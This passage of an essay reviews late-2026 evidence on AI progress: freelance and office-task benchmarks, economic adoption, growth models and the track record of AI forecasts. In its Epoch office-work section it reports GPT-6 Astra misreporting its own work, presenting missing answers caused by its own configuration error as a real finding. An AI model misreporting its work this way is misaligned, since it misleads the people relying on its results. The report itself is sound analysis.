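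The proof refutes the view that AI could only recombine what it had read. It is weaker evidence about other work, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. Riemann had stated the problem exactly, the relevant facts were in print, and a failed attempt wasted only computing power. Even among fields with checkable answers, a model can lead in one and trail in another. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the model set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematics tests while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software engineering index.

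### Freelance projects, where people judge the result

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built a test from freelance projects that clients had already paid for. For each project, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected the original brief and the files the human freelancer delivered. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, sound effects, data analysis and small web applications. The 240 projects took people 29 hours on average, and their median price was $200, according to the Dutch site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

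The AI receives the brief and the client's files and has up to 24 hours to do the work. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's version at least as good, so nearly finished work gets no partial credit.

In October 2025 the best AI scored 2.5%. Scale AI reviewed hundreds of failures by that system and others, and found that 46% fell short of a professional standard and 36% were incomplete or malformed, including truncated videos and empty folders. By July 2026 the record had risen to 15.8%, partly because the researchers had improved the software around the models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November.

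This rise is the best evidence that progress carries over to work that software can't grade. The index has no automatic grader, so the rise also undermines the idea that AI companies merely train their models to pass automatic tests.

The Center for AI Safety points out that the score has been doubling every three months. Two more doublings would take it past 100%, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success, which have no ceiling. A year ago there was one success for every 39 failures, and there are now about 27 for every 39. If the odds improved by the same factor over the next year, the score would reach about 95% by the end of 2027. That projection depends heavily on a single model. Claude Opus 5.5, in second place, scored 21.3%, and using that as the current score gives a projection of about 74%.

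The index covers only work that someone can do entirely at a computer. It leaves out projects that last for months, as well as finding clients, talking with them and agreeing on what to make. AI does best at audio, images, reports and looking things up, and worst at projects where many files have to fit together, such as a model of a house that must be right from every side. It also often fails at programming projects, despite its high scores on coding tests.

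General test scores still predicted success on these projects fairly well among the leading models of early autumn. The table shows their freelance scores alongside their October scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Capabilities index | Freelance projects done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 17.9% |
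| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 17.1% |

Four models with similar scores can't establish much, but the order is what one would expect if both tests partly measured the same ability.

### Office work, where the instructions are incomplete

Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a harder test in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, such as designing a graphic, writing a short research report and planning an experiment. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and a single attempt without help. Reviewers scored the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague.

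In October the two best models met 65% of these requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because they would have rejected or sent back every piece. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

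In the November rerun, which included newer models, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index was a poor guide to how the top models performed on these tasks.

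An AI that scores 82% on a test can be nearly useless for real work or close to automating it completely. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and the AI's chances of meeting them are independent. With an 82% chance on each, it would meet all 20 about 2% of the time, compared with 54% of the time if the chance were 97%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why steady improvement can look like failure for a long time and then lead to automation quite quickly.

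Epoch AI's method also misses some of that automation. It dropped a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing the tasks that AI masters, AI will fail the remaining ones however fast it improves. The test is also stricter than office work because it allows only one attempt, while a new employee can ask questions.

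Scores were even lower on GDPx, another November test. The research firm SemiAnalysis commissioned its 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners in 11 valuable fields, including chip design, law and finance. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model when GDPx was released completed 12% of the tasks, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In the finance task, the AI works on a mock takeover of a snack company and must find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, so they and Epoch AI disagree about which model is better at real work.

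A freelance brief comes with the right files, while a junior banker has to work out which files matter. That difference may explain much of the gap between 41% and 12%. But the GDPx tasks are also harder in other ways, and safety filters blocked some models from parts of the biology and cybersecurity work.

### Choosing between research proposals

Research taste is even harder to test, because the right choice may not become clear for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' opinions as the standard instead. Models had to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert. The experts therefore often disagreed among themselves.

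Tossing a coin would match 46 of the 92 labels on average, and 55 or more (60%) about one time in 25. Picking the best of several models makes a high score by chance even more likely, so this result is only weak evidence that AI had any taste of this kind in August. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

Because the test scores agreement with experts, a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them. But no other evidence suggests that the newer models have such judgment in safety research. Models failed in a similar way at Epoch AI, where they produced plenty of ideas but were bad at recognising which ones mattered.

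These tests suggest that skill on problems with checkable answers carries over to work that people judge, provided that someone has already written a clear brief. It carries over much less to deciding what the brief should be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, but researchers at the company choose which tasks to hand over.

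Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School calls the result "jagged AGI" in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He finds the gaps harder to describe than before because simple mistakes no longer cause them.

### How far AI has spread

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

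Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had grown to $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). That is less than a thousandth of world output. If it tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in the second half of 2028, or nearly 1% of the world economy. Revenue is an imperfect measure of economic change, because customers may get much more value than they pay for, and some of the revenue comes from start-ups spending their investors' money.

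Software is the industry where AI should have had the largest effect by now. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. One explanation is that coding is only part of releasing software. If coding had been about 36% of the work, which is plausible, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. The other explanation is that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing.

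*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm reversed did not rise, which suggests that code quality did not fall there. However, the reversal rate does not measure whether the additional changes were needed.

#### What employers do with the time

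Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) helps explain the gap between individual tasks and company results. Its economists held 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Only two companies had abolished a job completely because of AI and laid someone off. Two thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, according to an account of the study on the Hungarian site Qubit, *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). Nine had cut back on contractors, and one financial firm let go of well over a hundred contractors abroad. If a company can describe work precisely enough to send it overseas, it can also give that work to an AI.

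Automation ordered by management often stalled because it needed help from experts who did not want to build their own replacements. One manager complained that staff who saved ten hours a week spent them walking their dogs. The companies that gained most had reorganised jobs around AI, for example by having programmers also design the product and talk to customers. This fits the history of electric motors in factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

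These companies are Anthropic's customers, and the sample is neither random nor representative. The interviews are useful mainly because they show which effects on jobs to look for. If most employers respond to AI by leaving vacancies empty, hiring will weaken and beginners will find fewer openings long before any mass layoffs.

National productivity figures are even less sensitive to AI's effects. Suppose the 16% of employees who use AI every day get 20% more done and nobody else gains anything. Output per worker would then be about 3% higher. Spread over three years, that would add one percentage point a year to US productivity growth, which has averaged a little over 2% since the 1940s and often changes by more than a point from year to year. If the daily users gained only 10% and took half of it as free time, the addition would be about a quarter of a point a year, too small to distinguish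 from normal variation.

### Why output might explode

The argument for much faster growth doesn't depend on today's figures. It begins with the reason that economies grow slowly now. In the standard textbook formula, output is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. A country that doubles its capital but has the same number of workers gets only 26% more output, because there is nobody to run the extra machines. Investment alone therefore yields less and less, and the number of workers can't be increased by spending money.

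AI could change that. If AI systems and robots did all the work, output could buy more of everything that produces output. Doubling the machines would then double production:

Y = a × K

Here a is the value a machine produces in a year divided by its cost. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, it grows by s × a a year, ignoring wear. If it reinvested a quarter of its output and machines earned back their cost in a year, it would grow by 25% a year. If they earned it back in six months, it would grow by 50%. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) calls growth "explosive" above 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles in under three years.

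This growth would be exponential, no matter how fast it was. The growth rate itself would rise if some of the output paid for research that made the machines better or cheaper, because that would raise *a* as well. This would restore the old loop between population and ideas, with AI in place of people, so falling birth rates could not break it.

The argument requires AI to do all or nearly all of the work, including building robots, mining copper and getting permission for power stations. If AI can do only office work, the economy still depends on people for the rest.

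### The weakest link

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI can do eight hours of that work instantly. A person still needs two hours to meet the client and inspect the site, so the whole job becomes only five times faster. Improving the AI at the tasks it already does instantly would not speed up the job any further.

| Share of the job that AI does | Whole job, if AI's share is instant | Whole job, if AI does its share ten times as fast |
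|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. If people need many different things and can't easily substitute one for another, growth depends on the things that are essential and hard to improve. Farming, the classic example, employed roughly 40% of American workers around 1900 and now employs fewer than 2%, who produce far more food. Because food became cheap and people can eat only so much, another tenfold rise in farm productivity would hardly make the country richer. If AI makes legal drafting and software almost free, further improvements in them may also add little, and most spending may shift to care, housing and whatever else still takes people's time.

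This is a strong objection to a sudden explosion but a weaker one to very rapid change, because a fivefold gain is huge. If every job in the economy became five times as fast within ten years, output could grow by about 17% a year, well above anything a large country has sustained. Over 40 years, the same gain would come to about 4% a year, a good but familiar rate.

The human share of the work also need not stay at 20%. In the simple case where AI does its part instantly, the possible speed-up doubles each time the human share halves. Output could then grow by 41% a year if the share halved every two years, but by only 3.5%, close to today's rate, if it halved every 20 years. So the two sides disagree mainly about how fast the last human tasks will disappear, which depends only partly on better AI. A firm can redesign a job to avoid the slow step, as some firms interviewed by Anthropic did.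 But a law can require a human signature, a patient can insist on a human nurse, and a concrete foundation takes weeks to reach full strength even if AI planned the building.

### What a slow economy can disprove

Hanania asks where the transformation is, and timing is part of the answer. A year ago the best AI failed at more than 97% of the freelance projects, and even in July it failed at more than 80%. AI that couldn't do most of the work was unlikely to change the economy dramatically, so both sides should have expected no visible change in 2025, whatever anyone said at the time about benchmarks.

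A slow economy is even weaker evidence about whether there is a feedback loop inside AI companies. These companies employ thousands of researchers, in a US workforce of more than 160 million. If all those researchers became ten times as productive tomorrow, the direct effect on national output would be too small to notice. AI companies also face few of the obstacles that slow adoption in hospitals and law firms. Self-improvement could therefore continue for a year or more before anything unusual appeared in official statistics.

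The loop still depends partly on the wider economy, because AI companies buy chips with money from customers and investors. If most businesses still saw no effect on profit in 2028, customers might spend less and investors might stop covering the difference. The resulting shortage of computing power would slow the research. A weak economic effect is therefore poor evidence of how fast AI is improving now, but it could slow that improvement over several years.

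But people could say every year that the change is still inside the laboratories, and that defends only a claim about laboratories. A forecaster who predicts an economic transformation by 2030 can't excuse its absence by pointing out that AI research employs few people.

Such a forecaster could commit to a test now. If AI does 90% of the freelance projects acceptably and meets the employee standard at several ordinary employers, but US productivity growth still averages less than 3% over the following three years, then AI capability changes the economy much more slowly than she thought. The claim about laboratories needs a different test. If a company has AI do nearly all of its research for a year, and its new models improve at office work and freelance projects no faster than models did in 2026, then the feedback loop is weak, and slow economic change cannot explain the result.

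## How well past forecasts of AI have done

Few people who predict a singularity commit to tests like these in advance, but many have made smaller predictions with numbers and deadlines. Enough of those deadlines have passed to show who was wrong and in which direction. Over the past two years, most forecasters have expected too little progress. The famous failures promised too much too soon, which fits a common complaint that AI has been prone to repeated hype. Muehlhauser (2016) examined that complaint for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

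### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from four groups with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who had assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

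Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, the panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. LEAP regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders and others.

| Question | What others expected | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Mostly less than Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
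| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming puzzles) | Well below Todd on average | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion by end of 2026, for leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

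Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, which was more than three years too late. His revenue forecast is the only one that may prove too high.

He blames two mistakes. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Second, he extrapolated low scores by adding when he should have multiplied. If a score has risen from 2% to 4%, doubling again takes it to 8%, not 6%.

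Forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In December 2024, AI researchers' median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, in November. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

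These results are weaker evidence than the length of the list suggests. Scores in mathematics and programming rose together because models got better at reasoning about problems with checkable answers, so anyone who failed to predict that improvement got several questions wrong. Most of the questions also concerned capability or revenue. On GDP and employment, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect by now. Todd also has a stake in the result, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and publishes a newsletter about it. He does report his own mistakes in detail. He worked out the rule about company leaders after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it on new predictions or on predictions for periods much longer than six months.

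"Almost everyone" also leaves out a group that forecast well. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI helped analyse the results. Most respondents with experience in AI were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
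|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

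The respondents' median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was higher than the one Todd made months later for the end of 2026. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so accuracy about next year's test scores gives little reason to prefer either group's date for AGI.

### Hinton, Amodei and Musk

A forecast can be wrong about what AI will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, or what will follow. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the best-known mistake about what will follow. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. He also said it might take ten, according to The New Republic. Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that the other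 AI researchers on stage did not object.

The number of radiologists in the US grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Their average salary in 2025 was $571,000, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026).

Hinton (2026), in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, gives two main reasons for his mistaken prediction. First, demand for scans is elastic, meaning that people buy many more when the price falls. If AI lets each radiologist read twice as many scans and doctors respond by ordering 2.3 times as many, hospitals need 15% more radiologists. Second, he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and did nothing but read scans. Hinton still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all scans, and says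 he was "way early". He expects call centres to fare worse, because cheaper answers won't make people complain about their bills much more often.

Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) uses the failed forecast to argue against regulating AI, since even experts can't foresee its effects. The failure is a good reason to distrust what AI researchers say about other people's jobs, but it is weak evidence that AI itself will improve slowly.

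Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a forecast about AI coding that was wrong mainly in its timing. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported that this could destroy thousands of jobs. That autumn, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs* read the forecast charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and still judged that it had not come true.

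By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's products. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company's leaders put the share at over 90% if scripts and experiments are included. In September Claude wrote more than 90% of all contributions to the company's code, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. This was forecast to take at most six months, but at Anthropic it took 15 to 18, the slow end of Todd's range.

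Outside Anthropic, whether Amodei's prediction came true depends on which code is counted. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* gives a 2026 figure of 75% for Google and an older one of 20–30% for Microsoft. Daring Fireball had saved the prediction for a year expecting to laugh at it, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI might well be generating 90% of all new lines of code. That total includes the large amount of code that people who aren't professional programmers can now generate, most of which never reaches a company's products. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), though few firms are growing that fast.

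Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Nearly a year after that deadline, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but no model has done Epoch AI's office tasks to the standard the organization sets for an employee.

| Forecast | Capability | Date | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI reads scans better than radiologists within five years | Coming true slowly, by his account | Too early | Wrong: the profession grew |
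| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Right at Anthropic | 9 to 12 months too early | The company's staff grew more than fivefold |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | Not yet, except in some fields | At least 11 months too early | None stated |
| AI researchers, 2024: a famous open problem in mathematics solved around 2054 | Right that AI would do it | About 28 years too late | None stated |

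By August 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 12 forecasts it tracks, scoring one as a hit and four as misses. The hit was an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky had backed in a bet against Christiano. All four misses came from people who expected too much too soon. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, and extreme ones get more attention, so this is a poor sample of forecasters in general. The yearly predictions in the State of AI Report have done better, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. That 48% hit rate is still hard to judge without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made.

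### Biological Anchors

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, Biological Anchors. It was based on the amount of computation needed to train an AI system. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra estimated how many it would take to train AGI by averaging several guesses, including one based on the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated how fast companies' computing power would grow and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. She predicted that AGI would arrive when companies had enough computing power to train it, and her median date was about 2053.

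Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* finds that most of Cotra's forecast has held up very well. AI improved mainly because companies used more computing power, and she came close on both their spending and the falling price of computation. Her large error was in assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual gain multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while tripling it each year multiplies it by 243.

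Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, partly because the runs have become longer, which Cotra had left out. With algorithms becoming 30% more efficient each year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year, and a trillionfold increase takes 18 years. If algorithms triple in efficiency each year, it takes less than 12.

Cotra had taken the figure for algorithms mainly from one study of image recognition, which measured how much computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months, or a gain of about 68% a year. She then lowered the figure because researchers can improve faster on a simple test than on something as broad as AGI. Her caution was reasonable but moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks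 than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other main ones.

The 2053 date could still be right, since AGI has not arrived. But one of the inputs was wrong, and the same method gives a much earlier date with the correct figure. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022, and she finished third out of 421 in AI Digest's survey for 2025.

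### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The AI Futures Project shows how its members' median dates for AGI changed in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A few of the earliest dates are reconstructed from other forecasts the members had made.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
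| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In November 2026 the group's members put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, so their medians are now close to what Kokotajlo's was in 2024.

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the scenario centred on 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. The team's median forecasts then moved later, partly because it corrected its model and partly because METR had found that AI slowed experienced programmers.

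In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% they had predicted. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted, but its revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. They had also overestimated how much AI was helping research at the start of the forecast period.

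By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to 70–90%. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which seems not to have happened. It underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues chose how to combine these measures, and some other methods they tried gave higher figures. Still, few detailed scenarios about AI have been this accurate.

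Forecasters who use evidence well can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, which suggests he kept reacting too little to the news. His revisions since then don't show the same pattern, as the median moved four years later and then earlier by more than four years.

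Lifland's latest revision is harder to defend than Kokotajlo's. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was already November 2027 in August. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave only a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027. The superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, so he can hardly have given it more than a 15% chance of arriving in 2027. To move from 15% to 55%, he needs evidence that is about seven times as likely to appear if the milestone is coming in 2027 as if it isn't.

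METR's report could be evidence that strong if AI really is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, because this was very unlikely under the group's model. But a badly scaled index could have produced the same figure whether or not the milestone is near. The group was right to move its dates earlier, and Lifland's record gave some reason for a large move. A three-year move based mostly on one uncertain report still looks somewhat too large.

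### Surveys of experts

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median date was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The date moved 19 years earlier in eight years, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, contrary to the common joke that AGI is always the same number of years away.

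The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked researchers when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the median answer was 2098. That is 56 years later than the median for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though such machines should be able to do every job. Nobody has fully explained the gap. Only about 10% of the researchers replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less. AI Impacts published the answers in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them.

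Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's predictions for 32 milestones and found them "just right" overall.

Economists expect much less economic growth from AI than its developers do, even if AI improves quickly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Swedroe reports in *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* that 61% of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts' median forecast for economic growth was only 2.5% a year. Klement notes in *How fast is AI going to develop* that even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4%. Superforecasters expected the slowest AI progress, as they had in the earlier forecasts that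 Todd found too slow. Their doubts about economic growth are a separate claim that nobody can check for several years.

### Tournaments and the Brier score

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027, and it did, so he scores (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86. If the deadline had passed without a solution, he would have scored 0.005. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

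Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, average score by giving the probability they actually believe. If the chance really was 7%, a forecast of 7% scores 0.065 on average, compared with 0.070 for a forecast of 0% and 0.082 for a forecast of 20%. One terrible score can be bad luck, so tournaments average over many questions.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict catastrophic risks and related trends. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. This doesn't conflict with Todd's result, because the questions covered nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as well as AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that questions due in 2030 will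 help show whether people who predict well over two or three years also do so over eight.

Existing evidence for superforecasters' skill covers much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That result is little help in judging forecasts of AGI in 2040. Expecting things to stay much as they are usually works well over a few months, but it leads to large errors when a quantity doubles several times a year.

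AI systems are now competing in these tournaments. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters were still ahead in 2026, though the company sells their forecasts. By July the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the best AI systems matched superforecasters. In September an AI won the seasonal cup run by Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, and other AIs came second and fifth. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at this kind of forecasting. One tournament doesn't refute their prediction, but a few more results like it would.

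Metaculus also has long-running questions about AI itself. AI Forecast Ledger lists a Metaculus forecast of "weakly general" AI in 2028 as still open. In 2020, Lifland's median for a Metaculus milestone of that name was 2041. Weakly general AI requires less than AGI as most forecasters use the term, so a forecast date for one is not a forecast date for the other.

### Money, attention and old age

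Company leaders gain from predicting early dates, which attract investors and staff. Anthropic sells the tool that writes its code, so the 90% figure also advertises its product, and the company's stock market filing does not define a "contribution". Klement suspects that AI specialists' high growth forecasts are partly a case of "talking your own book". Yet company leaders were more accurate than superforecasters over Todd's 18 months, perhaps because they see models before anyone else does. Inside knowledge and a wish to sell shares would both have led them to predict fast progress, so we can't tell from a period of fast progress which influenced them more.

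Other groups have incentives too. People who work on the dangers of AI get more attention and funding when the danger looks close, and professional sceptics keep their audience by staying sceptical. Superforecasters lose points for being wrong about next month, but nobody will hold them to account in 2050 for the long-range forecasts they make now.

In March 2025 Anthropic made a longer-range forecast, telling the US government that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research describes this as the only official prediction of its kind. The forecast now looks right for mathematics. Amodei's forecast about code took three times as long to come true as he predicted, and if the same happens in the other disciplines, AI will reach that level in them around autumn 2030.

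Some suspect that people predict a singularity just in time to save themselves from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Each predicted date fell around the colleague's own seventieth birthday. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

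The Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict AI will arrive just before the end of their expected lives, fails on a larger sample. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked 95 predictions of AI and found dates scattered well before and well after the predictors' expected deaths. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity. The law also can't explain why AI researchers' median date moved 19 years closer in eight years, since their life expectancy hardly changed. Most of the people who now predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are young enough to live for decades after it.

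## How to form and revise a tempered forecast

No forecaster's record is good enough to settle when the singularity will begin, if it ever does, so any estimate has to combine several imperfect sources. Some well-informed people who do this end up between the two camps. They think AI is improving very fast and the feedback loop may be strong, but they spread their forecasts over decades because nobody knows how strong it is.

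### Two intermediate forecasts

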